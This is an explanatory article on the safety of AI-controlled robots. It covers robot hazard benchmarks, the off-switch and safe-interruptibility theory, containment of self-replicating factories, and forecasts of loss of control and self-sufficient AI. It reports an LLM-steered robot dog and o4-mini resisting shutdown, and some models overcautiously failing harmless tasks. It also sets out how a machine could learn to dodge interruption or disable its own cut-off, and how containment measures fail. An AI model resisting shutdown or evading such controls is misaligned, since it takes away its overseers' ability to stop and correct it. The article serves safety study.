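*Gemini Robotics ER 2* (2026), Google DeepMind's document on the model's limits, tells users not to use the model for safety-critical work, including healthcare and transport. Google DeepMind's *Responsibly advancing AI and robotics* says the feature that stops work when people approach "is not a guaranteed safety-rated system". This caution is right, because a model that usually notices people is useful as an extra safeguard but can't replace a sensor and stop circuit with a known failure rate.

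Zhu and colleagues tested newer models in November 2026 and had them carry out tasks rather than answer questions. Their benchmark, RoboRisk, has 92 tasks for a simulated robot arm and 13 for a real one. Some instructions are dangerous in themselves, such as putting a phone in water. Others are dangerous only if carried out in the obvious way, such as moving a cup to its coaster when a laptop lies between them. In a third group, the scene changes partway through the task, as when a cat jumps into the laundry basket where the robot is about to put a dumbbell. The remaining tasks test whether the model ignores instructions planted in the scene, and whether it remembers that a pan is hot when a person later asks to hold it.

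Zhu and colleagues found that six current models caused or risked harm in 9.06 to 76.92 per cent of runs. Claude Opus 5.5 dropped a phone into a bowl of water, and GPT-6 Astra carried a cup of milk over a power strip. The figures are not accident rates, because they include potential harm such as passing a knife over somebody's hand. The highest figure equals ten in thirteen, which suggests that it comes from the small set of tasks on the real robot, where a single task changes the rate by almost eight percentage points. Some models were so cautious around people on the real robot that they struggled to finish harmless work.

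### Thinking time as a hazard

Most of these tests pause the environment while the model chooses an action, but Xu and colleagues keep it running. Their simulated robot follows a route through a city with moving pedestrians and vehicles, wet and oily patches, and pedestrian signals. A run counts as safe only if the robot reaches its destination without a collision, a slip or trip hazard, or a traffic violation.

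Eight leading models completed 94.4 per cent of their trips, but only 0.7 per cent safely. To test how much the models' slow responses contributed to the unsafe trips, Xu and colleagues ran the most crowded routes twice, once with the world paused while the model chose each command and once with it still moving. Collisions averaged 3.3 per trip with the pauses and 40.7 without them. About 84 per cent of the collisions in the runs without pauses happened while the robot was waiting for its next command.

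Collisions rose to 62 per trip when the models were asked to reason harder, although their individual decisions were slightly better. Claude Fable 5, for example, took 51.9 seconds per answer at its higher setting instead of 5.8, and advanced 1.88 metres per decision instead of 1.69. A pedestrian walking at 1.4 metres per second covers about 8 metres in 5.8 seconds but 73 metres in 51.9. By the time the longer answer arrives, the picture it was based on is useless. This is a timing hazard, like the warehouse cart's late stop command.

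Forty collisions per trip surely overstates the danger on a real pavement, where most people would walk round a stopped robot. The prompts for the frozen and moving worlds also differed, so timing may not explain the whole difference. But the direction of the effect is convincing, and it is a good argument for having a fast onboard controller avoid people without waiting for the language model, and for letting that controller override the model's commands.

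### Resistance to shutdown

Barez and his colleagues found that safeguards trained for text can fail when the same model controls a robot. He concludes that safety should not depend on the model being right, and wants each robot to have a physical emergency brake and zones around people that its arms cannot enter.

The brake also matters because a model may interfere with a stop that depends on software. Palisade Research's *Shutdown Resistance in Large Language Models, on robots!* reports that in 2026 a robot dog steered by a language model acted to prevent its own shutdown in 3 of 10 physical trials and 52 of 100 simulated ones.

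Ambiguous instructions may explain this behavior, though it is easy to read as self-preservation. Researchers at Google DeepMind had already proposed that explanation for an earlier Palisade experiment, which involved only a computer. In their account, the model had a task to finish and a request to allow shutdown, and nothing made clear which took priority.

A participant in a one-week project run by BlueDot, which teaches AI safety, tested this on the computer version with OpenAI's o4-mini. With Palisade's instructions, which already asked the model to allow shutdown, it resisted in about 15 of 100 runs. With instructions that explicitly put shutdown first, it resisted in none of 100. A true rate of up to about 3 per cent could still produce that result by chance, but the fall is large and supports the ambiguity explanation for this model.

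Ambiguous instructions are a less certain explanation for the robot's resistance. Palisade found that explicit instructions to allow shutdown reduced resistance in simulation but didn't end it, and nobody seems to have repeated the robot experiment with the clearer wording. Ambiguity also wouldn't excuse resistance in a household robot, since people who tell a robot to finish the washing-up rarely add that being switched off takes priority. The EU rule that nothing may block a stop command has no exception for confusing instructions, and manufacturers can meet it most reliably with a hardware stop that bypasses the model.

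### The off-switch game

A hardware stop works only if someone can reach it in time. Theorists have therefore asked whether designers could give a robot a reason not to interfere with its off switch. Dylan Hadfield-Menell, Anca Dragan, Pieter Abbeel and Stuart Russell offered an answer in *The Off-Switch Game* (2017).

In the off-switch game, the robot's goal is to benefit a human, but it is unsure what would. It can carry out its plan at once, switch itself off, or propose the plan and wait for the human to either let it go ahead or switch the robot off.

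Suppose the robot's plan has a 0.6 probability of being worth +10 to the human and a 0.4 probability of being worth −20. Acting at once has an expected value of 0.6 × 10 − 0.4 × 20 = −2, and switching off is worth 0. If the human knows which case applies, they will allow the plan when it is good and switch the robot off when it is bad, so waiting for the human's decision has an expected value of 0.6 × 10 + 0.4 × 0 = 6. The robot therefore does best by letting the human decide whether to switch it off, because that decision reflects information the robot lacks.

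This reason disappears if the robot is certain. If it is sure the plan is worth +10, acting and waiting are both worth 10, so any loss from waiting makes acting better. If it puts the probability at 0.99, acting is worth 9.7 and waiting 9.9, so acting is better if the delay reduces the value by more than 0.2. The robot may also be overconfident. If it believes the probability is 0.99 when it is really 0.6, it will go ahead with a plan whose true expected value is −2.

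Human error also weakens the result. Let *e* be the probability that the human makes the wrong choice, whether the plan is good or bad. Waiting is then worth 0.6 × 10 × (1 − *e*) − 0.4 × 20 × *e*, or 6 − 14*e*. Waiting is better than switching off as long as *e* is below about 43 per cent, which most people could manage. If the robot is more confident that its plan is good, the human's error rate must be much lower for waiting to be the best choice.

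| Probability that the plan is good | Act at once | Switch off | Wait for a human who never errs | Human error rate above which waiting is no longer best |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0.6 | −2 | 0 | 6 | 43% |
| 0.8 | 4 | 0 | 8 | 33% |
| 0.95 | 8.5 | 0 | 9.5 | 9.5% |
| 1 | 10 | 0 | 10 | 0% |

Real supervisors make mistakes, as Waymo's remote agent did about the school bus in Austin. A robot that learned how often its supervisors were wrong might reasonably consult them less, including in the rare cases when the robot itself had misunderstood.

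The game also assumes that the robot is designed to pursue what the human wants and that it estimates its own uncertainty accurately. Nobody has shown that either is true of a language model steering a robot. The result is better read as advice to designers that a robot should stay uncertain about its goals and that asking should be quick and easy.

### Learning from interruptions

Training can also give a robot a reason to avoid its off switch. *Safely Interruptible Agents* (Laurent Orseau and Stuart Armstrong, 2016) explains how, using the example of a warehouse robot that can either stay inside and sort boxes or go outside and carry boxes in. Carrying is more important, so the robot's designers give it a larger reward for that. But it often rains, and half the time the robot goes out, a human has to switch it off and bring it back inside.

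The robot learns by reinforcement, trying actions and coming to prefer those followed by more reward. With invented figures, sorting might earn 6 points, a completed carrying trip 10, and an interrupted trip nothing. If half the trips outside are interrupted, they average 5 points, so the robot learns to stay inside and sort. The designers still want it to carry boxes on dry days, but the interruptions have in effect changed its task. In another building, it might learn to avoid interruption by using whichever door the supervisor isn't watching.

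Orseau and Armstrong propose treating the interruption as a temporary change in the robot's own behaviour and keeping it out of what the robot learns about its task. When the human presses the button, a separate rule overrides the robot's choice and sends it back inside. The robot then learns as if it had chosen that action itself. They call a robot safely interruptible if, despite the interruptions, it eventually learns the behaviour that would be best without them.

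Whether this works depends on the learning method. Q-learning, a common one, estimates the value of each action in each situation. After an action brings reward *r* and leads to a new situation *s*′, Q-learning moves its estimate for that action towards *r* + *γ* max *Q*(*s*′, *a*′), where *γ* is a discount on later rewards and the maximum is over every action *a*′ available in *s*′. Suppose *γ* is 1, stepping outside earns nothing by itself, and once outside, carrying a box is worth 10 and going back is worth 0. Q-learning then values stepping outside at 10, because it counts the best available next action even when the human has forced a different one.

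Another method, Sarsa, estimates values using the action the robot actually takes next. When half the trips are interrupted, its estimate for stepping outside is 5, so the robot stays indoors. Orseau and Armstrong show that Q-learning is safely interruptible under suitable conditions, and that Sarsa is not but becomes so with a small change.

One condition of the proof is that some interruptions fail at first, with such failures becoming ever rarer. If every interruption took effect, the robot might never learn what happens when it carries on. With a physical robot, these failures would be acceptable if the worst outcome were that it got wet, but not if the button protected somebody's hand. In that case, the maker would have to do this part of the learning in simulation. The remedy also works only if the robot records that it went back inside. If a human carries the robot in while its program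 records an attempt to fetch a box, the estimate for fetching still falls.

The robot also never learns to avoid rain, so somebody has to keep interrupting it. If the designers want it to stay dry on its own, they have to add a penalty for getting wet to its reward.

A language model with fixed weights doesn't learn from each press of a stop button. It may still reason about shutdown from its instructions alone, which safe interruptibility doesn't address. But developers can train models on records of earlier runs, as Xu and colleagues did to reduce collisions in their simulated city. If developers score interrupted runs in these records as failures, training may teach the model to avoid shutdown. They can prevent this by scoring a run as a success when the robot stops promptly on command, even if it leaves its task unfinished.

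## Self-replicating factories and how they might be contained

A stop button halts one robot. If robots could build more robots without human help, those still running could replace any that people stopped. They could also make the new batteries, tyres and joints that a runaway robot eventually needs, which is why writers on AI takeover are interested in self-replicating factories. Nobody has built one, but engineers have studied for decades how one might work and how people might contain it.

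### A machine that copies itself

Around 1950 the mathematician John von Neumann described a machine floating in a "sea" of spare parts. It has an arm and a memory tape of instructions. The machine picks up a part, checks whether it is the one specified on the tape, and throws it back if not. It joins the right parts together until it has built a duplicate of itself with a blank tape. It then copies its own tape onto the blank one and switches the duplicate on.

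Von Neumann's machine follows the instructions on a tape to build a new body, then copies the tape without interpreting it, as a photocopier copies a page. The tape therefore has to describe only the body. This resolves an old objection that a machine building itself from a description would need the description to contain itself, and so on without end.

But the machine is given its parts, and copying can be trivial if the surroundings already contain nearly finished machines. *Advanced Automation for Space Missions* (Freitas and Gilbreath, 1982), the report of a NASA summer study, gives the example of a row of robots that are complete except for a fuse. The first robot plugs a fuse into its neighbour, which starts working. In a sense it has reproduced, but someone else built nearly all of the copy. At the other extreme, a machine would make its copy from rock, using sunlight for energy.

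Engineers measure the difference by closure, the share of a self-replicating factory's parts that it can make without outside supply. The fuse robots' closure is practically zero.

### NASA's lunar factory

In the summer of 1980, the NASA study group designed a factory that would use rock as raw material and sunlight for power. It would land on the Moon as a 100-ton "seed", roughly the payload of four Apollo missions, and unfold into a disc 120 metres across.

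Five paving robots would melt the lunar soil with concentrated sunlight and cast it into a floor of basalt slabs. Mining robots would dig up more soil around the edge and haul it to a chemical plant, which would separate out metals and other elements. A fabrication section would cast parts and finish them with lasers, and an assembly section would turn the parts into machines. Mobile robots would install and repair the machines. A central computer would run the factory, and a roof of solar cells would cover it.

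After a year of setting itself up, the seed would make 100 tons of its own components a year, enough for one complete copy. The team provisionally assumed this replication time and then estimated the mass of each subsystem. The estimates totaled between 63 and 146 tons, which is consistent with a 100-ton seed but doesn't show that the seed could copy itself in a year.

The team thought complete closure was possible in principle but expected partial closure to be more practical at first. Earlier studies of manufacturing in space had estimated closure at 90 to 96 per cent. Engineers call the parts that must be supplied from outside "vitamin parts", after the nutrients that a body needs in small amounts but can't make. They include microelectronics, ball bearings and precision instruments, which are hard to make but light enough to send from Earth.

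A factory would have to process much more soil to obtain the last few per cent of its materials than to obtain the rest. The team calculated that it could obtain over 90 per cent of the material it needs by processing 2 to 14 kilograms of soil for each kilogram of product. Obtaining all of it would take 45 kilograms of soil if the designers used only 18 elements, and nearly 3,000 kilograms if they used the same 84 elements as American industry. These figures cover only the raw materials, and the factory would still have to manufacture components from them, such as computer chips from silicon.

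### How quickly the copies add up

If every factory builds one copy of itself in a time *T*, the number of factories after a time *t* is

*N*(*t*) = *N*₀ × 2^(*t*/*T*)

where *N*₀ is the number at the start. One factory that doubles yearly becomes 2¹⁰, or 1,024, in ten years and over a million in twenty. The result depends heavily on *T*. If copying takes two years instead of one, there are only 32 factories after ten years.

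The NASA team's own table shows this effect. It counts two calendar years for each working year, presumably because a solar-powered factory stands idle through the two-week lunar nights. Including the time for setting up, the first seed has become 1,024 factories only in calendar year 22. Together they make 102,400 tons a year. (The report's text gives a formula that would make this 1,000 tons, evidently a slip.)

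Growth would be faster if all the factories worked together on each new copy, because each copy would be ready sooner and could help build the next one. The number of factories would then multiply by about 2.72 each working year instead of by 2, just as money grows faster when interest is added continuously instead of once a year. At that rate, output would pass a million tons a year in the tenth working year.

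Neither kind of growth can continue forever. About three billion seeds would cover the Moon, and one seed could reach that number in only 32 doublings. Growth could slow well before then, because a factory surrounded by others has nowhere to put its next copy unless it can send the parts further away.

Imported parts impose a much earlier limit. A factory of mass *M* and closure *c* must import (1 − *c*)*M* of parts for each copy it makes. If people supply *S* tons of these parts a year, the factories can make at most *S* / ((1 − *c*)*M*) copies a year in total, however many factories there are.

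Suppose each factory weighs 100 tons and people send 50 tons of vitamin parts a year. At 95 per cent closure each copy needs five tons of imports, so the factories can make no more than ten copies a year. At 99 per cent closure the limit is 50 copies a year.

| Year | Factories with full closure | With 99% closure | With 95% closure |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 1 | 1 | 1 |
| 2 | 4 | 4 | 4 |
| 4 | 16 | 16 | 16 |
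| 6 | 64 | 64 | 36 |
| 8 | 256 | 164 | 56 |
| 10 | 1,024 | 264 | 76 |

All three columns are identical for the first four years, so no one could tell from early growth whether the limit would hold. After that, the number of factories with imported parts stops doubling and rises by a fixed amount each year. Repairs tighten the limit further. If each working factory also wears out half a ton of imported parts a year, 50 tons can maintain at most 100 factories, with nothing left to build new ones.

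### The unpluggability problem

The NASA team was not very worried about controlling large factories. People on Earth could override a factory's computer, and a special radio signal could cut the main power supply to one factory or all of them. The team thought a factory would be easier to shut down than a living thing because its power comes from a central source, whereas every cell in a living thing produces its own energy. It was more worried about replicators weighing between 100 kilograms and 10 tons, which could become too numerous for people to control directly.

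The team also asked whether people could always pull the plug, and called this the "unpluggability problem". Part of the problem is social, because a society can come to depend on a machine so much that switching it off does more harm than leaving it on. The team's examples were the computers of 1980 and the US Social Security Administration, which pays pensions.

The other part is technical, because a machine might learn to stop people from unplugging it. The team tried to identify the simplest machine that could find and disable its own built-in cut-off. They concluded it would need at least four abilities: forming new concepts, inspecting itself, writing its own programs and rebuilding its own hardware. They did not know whether these four would be enough.

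Leaving out one of the four capabilities might help contain a self-replicating factory, but the factory would need most of them for its ordinary work. It can't repair itself without inspecting itself, and a machine that builds copies of its own hardware can presumably also rebuild the original. The team thought that a factory in unfamiliar surroundings would probably have to reprogram itself as well. A machine whose job includes rewiring could also disable a hard-wired cut-off. The team concluded that guaranteeing the good behaviour of an intelligent replicating system was close to impossible.

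The four abilities matter only if the machine defeats the cut-off on purpose, but a cut-off can also fail by accident. Each new factory would contain a radio receiver built by another factory, and if a batch of receivers were faulty, the factories containing them would not respond to the signal.

### Containment proposals and their weaknesses

The most straightforward way to contain a replicating factory is to make it depend on vitamin parts, which it cannot make itself, so that people can stop its growth by withholding them. The part could be one that is hard to make and easy to count, such as a control chip with a serial number. However, the factory might keep growing for some time from a stockpile. It may also find a substitute, or somebody may sell it the part.

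The NASA team expected a black market of this kind. It suggested that a manufacturer might prefer to sell "mule" factories, which make goods but lack some program or process they need to copy themselves. Buyers would want "bootstrap kits" to supply what was missing. The team doubted that any government or company could hold back the spread of the technology for long.

Commercial pressure probably threatens containment more than smuggling does. Importing parts is expensive, especially to the Moon, so the owner has a reason to make more of them on site. The NASA team devised a step-by-step procedure for finding gaps in closure and adding machines to fill them. An engineer who followed it to save on freight would be removing the containment, perhaps without realizing it.

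A self-replicating machine can also get its instructions from outside. *Kinematic Self-Replicating Machines* (Freitas and Merkle, 2004) describes a "broadcast architecture", in which the machine has no description of itself and no computer. A transmitter sends it instructions for each movement in turn, and if the transmissions stop, the machine can do nothing. Freitas and Merkle call this "inherently safe" and compare it to a living cell, whose nucleus sends chemical instructions to as many as ten million protein-making structures. Because the machine holds no program to pass on, copying errors also can't build up over generations.

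A real factory would need to store some instructions so that it could shut down safely if the signal failed while a furnace was full of molten metal, just as a drone needs a lost-link procedure. Somebody could also add a memory to the factory and record the broadcast. The NASA team estimated that describing its seed would take about 272 billion bits, or 34 gigabytes, which now fits on a cheap memory stick. An intruder could imitate the transmitter unless the factory checked that each instruction was genuine, which would require a small computer.

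The transmitter's safety also depends on who or what controls it. If an AI system writes and sends the instructions, people must be able to stop it from transmitting. Freitas and Merkle distinguish replicators that any one of several controllers can run alone from those whose controllers must cooperate. The second kind is much easier to stop, because if a replicator runs only when the instructions from three transmitters agree, people need to block only one of them.

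A copy counter stops replication after a set number of generations. *Self-replicating systems* describes a NASA design, credited to von Tiesenhausen and Darbro (1980), in which each factory builds three copies and then switches to making goods. After three generations there are 1 + 3 + 9 + 27 = 40 factories, and copying ends.

But a counter has to work in every copy. Suppose one copy in 1,000 has a counter that never reaches its limit, and the limit is ten yearly doublings. The first factory and its descendants will have made 1,023 copies by then, and the chance that all their counters work is 0.999 to the power of 1,023, or about 36 per cent. A factory with a broken counter keeps copying itself after the others stop, and if its copies inherit the fault, they will eventually outnumber the rest. The NASA team also warned that a machine that neglected its other tasks to reproduce could come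 to dominate the population.

Checking each new program against several stored originals would make such errors very rare, but it would not stop a person or a sufficiently capable machine from changing the counter deliberately. The team considered leaving the safeguard out of the machine's stored description of itself, so that the machine would have no record of it. They decided this would probably not work either, because a machine can in theory copy itself by examining its own body instead of reading a description.

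Finally, designers can make the factory depend on a fuel or a site that it can't reproduce. A factory powered by a nuclear reactor it could not build would have a fixed energy supply, and people could withhold the fuel. The NASA team rejected a reactor partly because it would be hard to replicate, and chose solar cells, which the factory could make. That choice was sensible for a factory meant to grow, but it gave up a good means of containment.

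A site contains a factory only while the factory makes nothing that can leave. A factory on the Moon couldn't reach Earth by itself, but the team also wanted its factories to produce space probes, landers and seeds for other worlds. On Earth, the site also has to be small. In 1956 the mathematician Edward Moore imagined artificial plants that would float in the sea, extract minerals and copy themselves. They would depend on seawater, but they could still spread throughout the ocean.

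If all of this failed, the NASA team suggested, people could build predator machines to take replicators apart. The predators would have to be deployed early. If each one dismantles a factory a week, 20 predators are enough to cancel the growth of 1,024 factories that double yearly, but after ten more years of doubling, it would take over 20,000. The predators would also need to be contained, particularly if people let them replicate to catch up.

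### The industrial explosion

The NASA team pointed out that human industry as a whole already makes all of its own machines, so it has complete closure as long as people do the work. The modern argument builds on this point, but is about what would happen if AI and robots replaced the workers in the existing economy, rather than how to pack a whole economy into 100 tons.

In *The industrial explosion*, written for Forethought, an organisation that researches the effects of advanced AI, Hadshar and Davidson (2025) argue that robots would build factories that build more robots, with each round adding capacity for the next. Davidson and MacAskill, in *When will AI transform the physical world?*, divide the process into three phases: AI first directs human workers, then robots replicate without them, and eventually machines build things atom by atom.

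Forethought's estimates of the doubling time differ greatly between these phases. *How fast is post AGI growth*, Forethought's interview with the physicist Damon Binder, gives a headline figure of roughly a year for an economy in which labour is free. The figure comes from input-output tables, which record how much each industry buys from the others. Davidson and MacAskill discuss a case for doubling every week.

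The yearly estimate depends on how much capital an economy needs to produce its output. As a simplified example, suppose its machines and buildings are worth three years of output. If it puts all its output into more machines and buildings, and nothing wears out, it grows by a third each year and doubles in about 2.4 years. To double in one year, it would need far less capital for the same output. It could reduce the capital it needs by running its factories day and night and no longer building homes and offices for workers it no longer has. That makes a doubling time of a year or two plausible if the economy is fully automated, which the calculation assumes.

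The weekly figure is much more speculative, because doubling that fast would require manufacturing technology that nobody has. Some organisms double in less than a week, and a reader of Hadshar and Davidson's article objects to treating biology as a speed limit at all, since evolution need not have found the fastest design. That is true, but a microbe in warm broth, like NASA's robot with its supply of fuses, gets most of what it needs ready-made from its surroundings. Its doubling time therefore doesn't show how fast a machine that has to start with ore could double.

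Mining is an obstacle because after ten yearly doublings, the factories would need about a thousand times as much material a year as at the start. Binder argues that scarcity is not a hard barrier, which is plausible for iron and aluminium because both are abundant in the Earth's crust. It is less clear how quickly anyone could open the mines. A large mine today often takes more than a decade to open. Part of that time goes to getting permits, which robots would not by themselves speed up, although they could shorten the digging.

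Energy sets a firmer limit. Humanity uses about 20 terawatts of power, and 13 doublings would raise that to about 164,000 terawatts, nearly all the sunlight that reaches the Earth. Yearly doubling could therefore continue on Earth for little more than a decade, although that would be more than enough time to transform the planet.

Chips are today's vitamin parts. They weigh very little, every robot needs them, and making advanced ones requires some of the world's most complicated machines, a market dominated by the Dutch company ASML. Until robots could build and run chip plants and make the equipment inside them, the supply of chips from human-run plants would limit robot production, much as the 50 tons of imports limited the lunar factories. Many robots can use older chips, though, which more companies know how to make.

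Governments could also ban the growth of self-replicating factories. Binder argues that such restraint would be unstable because a country that held back would fall behind one that didn't. But rivals sometimes agree on limits when each can check what the other is doing, and mines and power stations are at least easier to see from a satellite than computer programs are.

Robot production in 2026 is growing much more slowly than any of these estimates. Epoch AI's *How fast could robot production scale up* puts the average doubling time across all kinds of robot at about three years, or roughly a tenfold increase in a decade. Output can't rise far above that trend until companies have built new factories. High-precision reducers, the gearboxes that turn a motor's fast spin into slow, strong movement, currently limit humanoid production to about 500,000 a year, though Epoch AI expects this ceiling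 to rise as suppliers respond. China's reported shipments in the first half of 2026 imply humanoid output of at least 80,000 a year, about a sixth of the ceiling, so Epoch AI's description of the ceiling as about 30 times current output seems out of date.

Nobody seems to publish a figure for how much of robot production is automated, and a single percentage could mislead. In 1980 the Japanese company Fujitsu Fanuc announced a plant in which robots would make other robots with only about 100 supervisors. Assembly there would be highly automated, but the plant would still depend on other companies for steel, bearings and electronics, so its closure (the share of its own inputs it can produce) would be low. A more useful measure would be how long a robot factory could keep working if people stopped supplying it. Today's factories would probably run out of gearboxes or chips within weeks.

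## Robots in the literature on losing control of AI

Robot factories still depend on human suppliers, so an AI that got rid of people today would soon lose its electricity and spare parts. Writers on AI risk disagree about how much this protects people. General analyses of losing control hardly discuss this dependence, because they are mostly about software.

### Analyses that leave robots out

Bengio and colleagues list seven capabilities that could help an AI system undermine human control: carrying out long plans, deceiving people, working out what people believe, recognising when it is being tested, evading monitoring, persuading people to act for it, and copying itself to new computers. A system could do all of this without a physical body, and Bengio and colleagues mention no robots in their discussion of loss of control.

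Having a body gives a deceptive model more ways to do damage, but doesn't make it more deceptive. Bengio and colleagues assess a system's opportunity to cause harm by looking at how critical its surroundings are, what channels it can act through and what it has permission to do. Their examples are mostly digital, such as cloud computing, financial transactions and online accounts, but the same questions apply to a language model that directs a hospital robot. If the robot carries a staff badge, the model can get into the drug storeroom, which it could not do as a chatbot on the hospital's website.

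Bengio and colleagues also set aside "passive" loss of control, in which people rely on AI so heavily that they can no longer oversee it. Robots could contribute to this without any of the seven capabilities. In a 2026 post on the Effective Altruism Forum, Alt, Burns-Mill and Nelson describe how companies redesign warehouses and ports around machines while workers lose the skills to run these sites by hand. They compare the result to a city built for cars, which planners now struggle to change back. This is plausible, and although it would happen slowly enough for people to see it coming, they might still fail to prevent it, as they did with cars.

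### Degrees of loss of control

Apollo Research's *Loss of Control Playbook* (Stix, Hallensleben and colleagues, 2025) proposes treating loss of control as a spectrum. It plots 12 scenarios from the literature by how badly they would affect people and how hard it would be to interrupt the harm, and derives three degrees from the plot. A "deviation" causes some harm or inconvenience, but less economic damage than the US government's threshold for a national-level event. "Bounded" loss of control causes great damage and is difficult but possible to contain. "Strict" loss of control means human extinction, which is much narrower than the strict definition of Bengio and colleagues.

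The runaway drones and stalled robotaxis were all deviations on this scale. Stix and colleagues looked at how other industries use the term "loss of control" and found that in aviation it can mean that a remote pilot can't command an unmanned aircraft. They concluded that such meanings don't settle what the term should mean for AI. Their own boundaries are rough, as they acknowledge, because they used economic impact as a stand-in for both severity and persistence.

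They advise controlling what surrounds an AI system, because researchers don't yet understand its capabilities and propensities well enough. An organisation should first ask whether it is putting the system somewhere high-stakes, such as a power grid or an army, and whether a failure there could spread to other systems. It should then give the system only the "affordances" (means of affecting the world) that its task requires, and only the permissions needed to use them.

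A hospital robot that delivers medicines may not need an arm, since nurses could take the medicines from a locked drawer. If it needs one to press lift buttons, the hospital should list everything else the arm could do, such as pulling a fire alarm or unplugging a ventilator.

Permissions are harder to enforce on a robot arm than on a program. An operating system can let a program read a file without letting it change the file, but a robot hand that can press one button can also press the one next to it. It is therefore safer to limit the robot's affordances, meaning what it is physically able to do. A short reach or a weak gripper still limits the robot when its software violates its permissions.

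Stix and colleagues expect economic and strategic pressure to push in the opposite direction. They think society will probably reach a "state of vulnerability", in which AI systems have, or could get, enough access and capability to cause loss of control once something triggers it. The trigger could be misalignment, where a system pursues goals its developers did not intend, or an ordinary malfunction. They conclude that society is very likely to face a loss-of-control threat eventually, even if researchers solve misalignment.

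The robot cases support the point about malfunctions, since the Fire Scout that flew towards Washington had a software fault and no goals of its own. They give less support to the idea that AI systems will keep gaining access, because California took Waymo's cars off its freeways six days after three of them drove into a closed section of Route 101. Officials may find it harder to withdraw access when the failures are less visible or when a whole economy relies on the machines.

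### Evidence for the components

If loss of control depends on certain capabilities and propensities, researchers can test AI systems for them. In *Assessing the Empirical Evidence for Loss of Control from Agentic General-Purpose AI*, Uuk, Koivula and colleagues (2026) review 19 studies that do this, covering eight properties. For each study, three members of the team separately judged whether it measured the property it claimed to, whether it covered the whole property, and whether its results would hold outside the experiment.

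They rate the evidence for six of the properties as "weakly plausible": agency, strategic deception, reward hacking (scoring well without doing the intended task), goal misgeneralisation (learning the wrong goal from training), persuasion and self-preservation. They rate situational awareness, a system's knowledge of itself and its circumstances, as "weakly implausible". They call autonomous replication "speculative" because the only two studies conflict.

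"Weakly plausible" describes the quality of the evidence, not a probability. It means the studies point towards the property but have serious weaknesses. None of the 19 studies scored well on whether its results would hold in real use. Uuk and colleagues suggest that no responsible study could score well on this for the most dangerous properties, presumably because a fully realistic test of whether a model can escape would have to let it try. They also included only models released up to mid-2025.

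None of the eight properties involves moving, building or repairing anything, so the rating doesn't measure whether an AI could keep itself running without people. This omission makes sense for a review of general-purpose AI.

### What writers on embodied AI add

Perlo, Robey and colleagues (2025), in *Embodied AI*, sort the risks of such systems into four classes:

- Physical risks include accidents and deliberate attacks, for example by someone who tricks a robot's language model into ignoring its safeguards.
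- Informational risks include home robots that record their owners or tell them falsehoods.
- Economic risks include lost jobs, and wealth and power concentrated among the people who own robots.
- Social risks include discrimination, unclear liability and unhealthy attachments to robots.

Perlo and colleagues mention misaligned behaviour as one possible cause of accidents, but do not treat loss of control as a separate class. They also raise the possibility of a coup that uses robots. Alt and colleagues explain that a coup normally needs the cooperation of thousands of soldiers, but in a heavily automated army it might need only a few commanders. This would not be loss of control in the strict sense, because the plotters would still control the robots, though everyone else would have lost control of the government.

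Perlo and colleagues recommend more safety research, mandatory testing and certification, clearer liability, and plans for dealing with economic upheaval. They want industry to write standards in the meantime because laws take longer. The humanoid stopping standard was still a committee draft in June 2026, which suggests that industry standards can be slow too. Their policy analysis covers the United States, the European Union and Britain, but not China, which installed 295,045 industrial robots in 2024, 54 per cent of the world total, according to figures cited by Liu.

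Liu divides the delay in governing robots into three lags. Observational lag is the time before anyone can reliably see where robots are working and what they have changed. Institutional lag is the time between a verified signal and a response with real force, such as a new legal obligation or a formal review. Distributive lag is the time before help reaches the workers and regions that lose out. Liu proposes standard reports on where robots are in use and rules that hold companies responsible for the parts of the technology they control. He also proposes interventions that start when set indicators change, and adjustment funds that pay out automatically.

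His main concern is work and inequality, but his lags also help in thinking about safety. Robotaxis do fairly well by this measure. California's freeway ban came about six weeks after the first closed-lane incident that autumn, and China froze new permits within a month of the Wuhan stoppage. Humanoids do much worse at the first step because nobody has to report their accidents.

In *The Case for Physical AI Safety*, Bear Häon and Kaylene Stocking argue that hardly anyone is researching how to make general-purpose robot models safe. By mid-2026, companies had raised more than $18.7 billion for such models and humanoids, while dedicated safety funding, as far as Häon and Stocking know, "rounds to zero". They published the paper through their new organisation, the Physical AI Safety Institute (PAISI), which is seeking donations. Their comparison leaves out safety work inside companies, such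 as Google DeepMind's ASIMOV tests, but even a generous allowance for that work would leave a very large gap.

PAISI also argues that an owner or thief can more easily remove a model's safeguards when the model runs on the robot itself. A chatbot's maker runs the model on its own servers, where it can block requests. Robot makers have good reasons to put the model on the robot, because a slow or broken connection could cause an accident. Alt and colleagues add that shutting down a fleet of these robots may mean sending people to many warehouses, hospitals and homes. They also worry that a robot with hands could disable a safety device on its own body, though they cite no case of one doing so.

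### How soon an AI could do without people

An AI that did without people would need robots to build and maintain its infrastructure as well as to defend itself. *Self-sufficient AI* (Cotra, 2026) describes a population of AI systems that could go on copying itself if every human suddenly died. Its robots would have to maintain power stations, mine pure quartz, turn it into silicon wafers and then chips, and construct the buildings that house them. AI Impacts argues that until robots can do this work, an AI that killed everyone would also destroy itself, because people run the power plants.

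This gives an AI a reason to wait but doesn't prevent it from acting. The argument assumes that the AI needs to survive to achieve its goal and understands what it depends on. An AI able to kill everyone would probably know that it needs electricity. But it might act anyway if it was following a malicious person's orders or if its goal did not require it to survive.

*How Long Until AI Doesn't Need Humans?* is a debate between Cotra, who works at the AI evaluation organisation METR, and the journalist Timothy B. Lee. Cotra thinks self-sufficient AI is more likely than not within ten years. Lee puts the chance at under 10 per cent within 20 years, with a median estimate of 50 years and a 10 to 20 per cent chance that it never happens.

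Today's robot numbers are small by either standard. Based on China's share, companies worldwide installed about 546,000 industrial robots in 2024. If robots last ten years and companies installed no more per year on average before then, at most about 5.5 million are in use. Most are arms fixed to a factory floor, and even in manufacturing there is only about one robot for every 56 employees. Humanoids are much rarer. At the rate of early 2026, Chinese makers ship about 80,000 a year.

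Cotra thinks an AI civilisation of reasonable size would need millions of bodies, while Lee talks of 100 million to a billion. The table shows how long it would take to build various numbers of humanoids if production starts at 80,000 a year. It compares doubling every year, Cotra's example of a clear trend, with doubling every three years, the rate Epoch AI reports for robots of all kinds.

| Humanoids built | If output doubles every year | If output doubles every three years |
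|---|---|---|
| 1 million | 4 years | 6 years |
| 10 million | 7 years | 15 years |
| 100 million | 10 years | 25 years |
| 1 billion | 14 years | 35 years |

With yearly doubling, even Lee's numbers would be reached in 10 to 14 years, close to his own estimate of 10 to 20 years for going from a working prototype to 100 million robots or more. Much of the disagreement is therefore about whether today's humanoids count as that prototype. Cotra thinks they mainly lack good enough AI, which could make existing bodies useful. Lee thinks the bodies are also inadequate, especially the hands, which have far less sense of touch than a person's.

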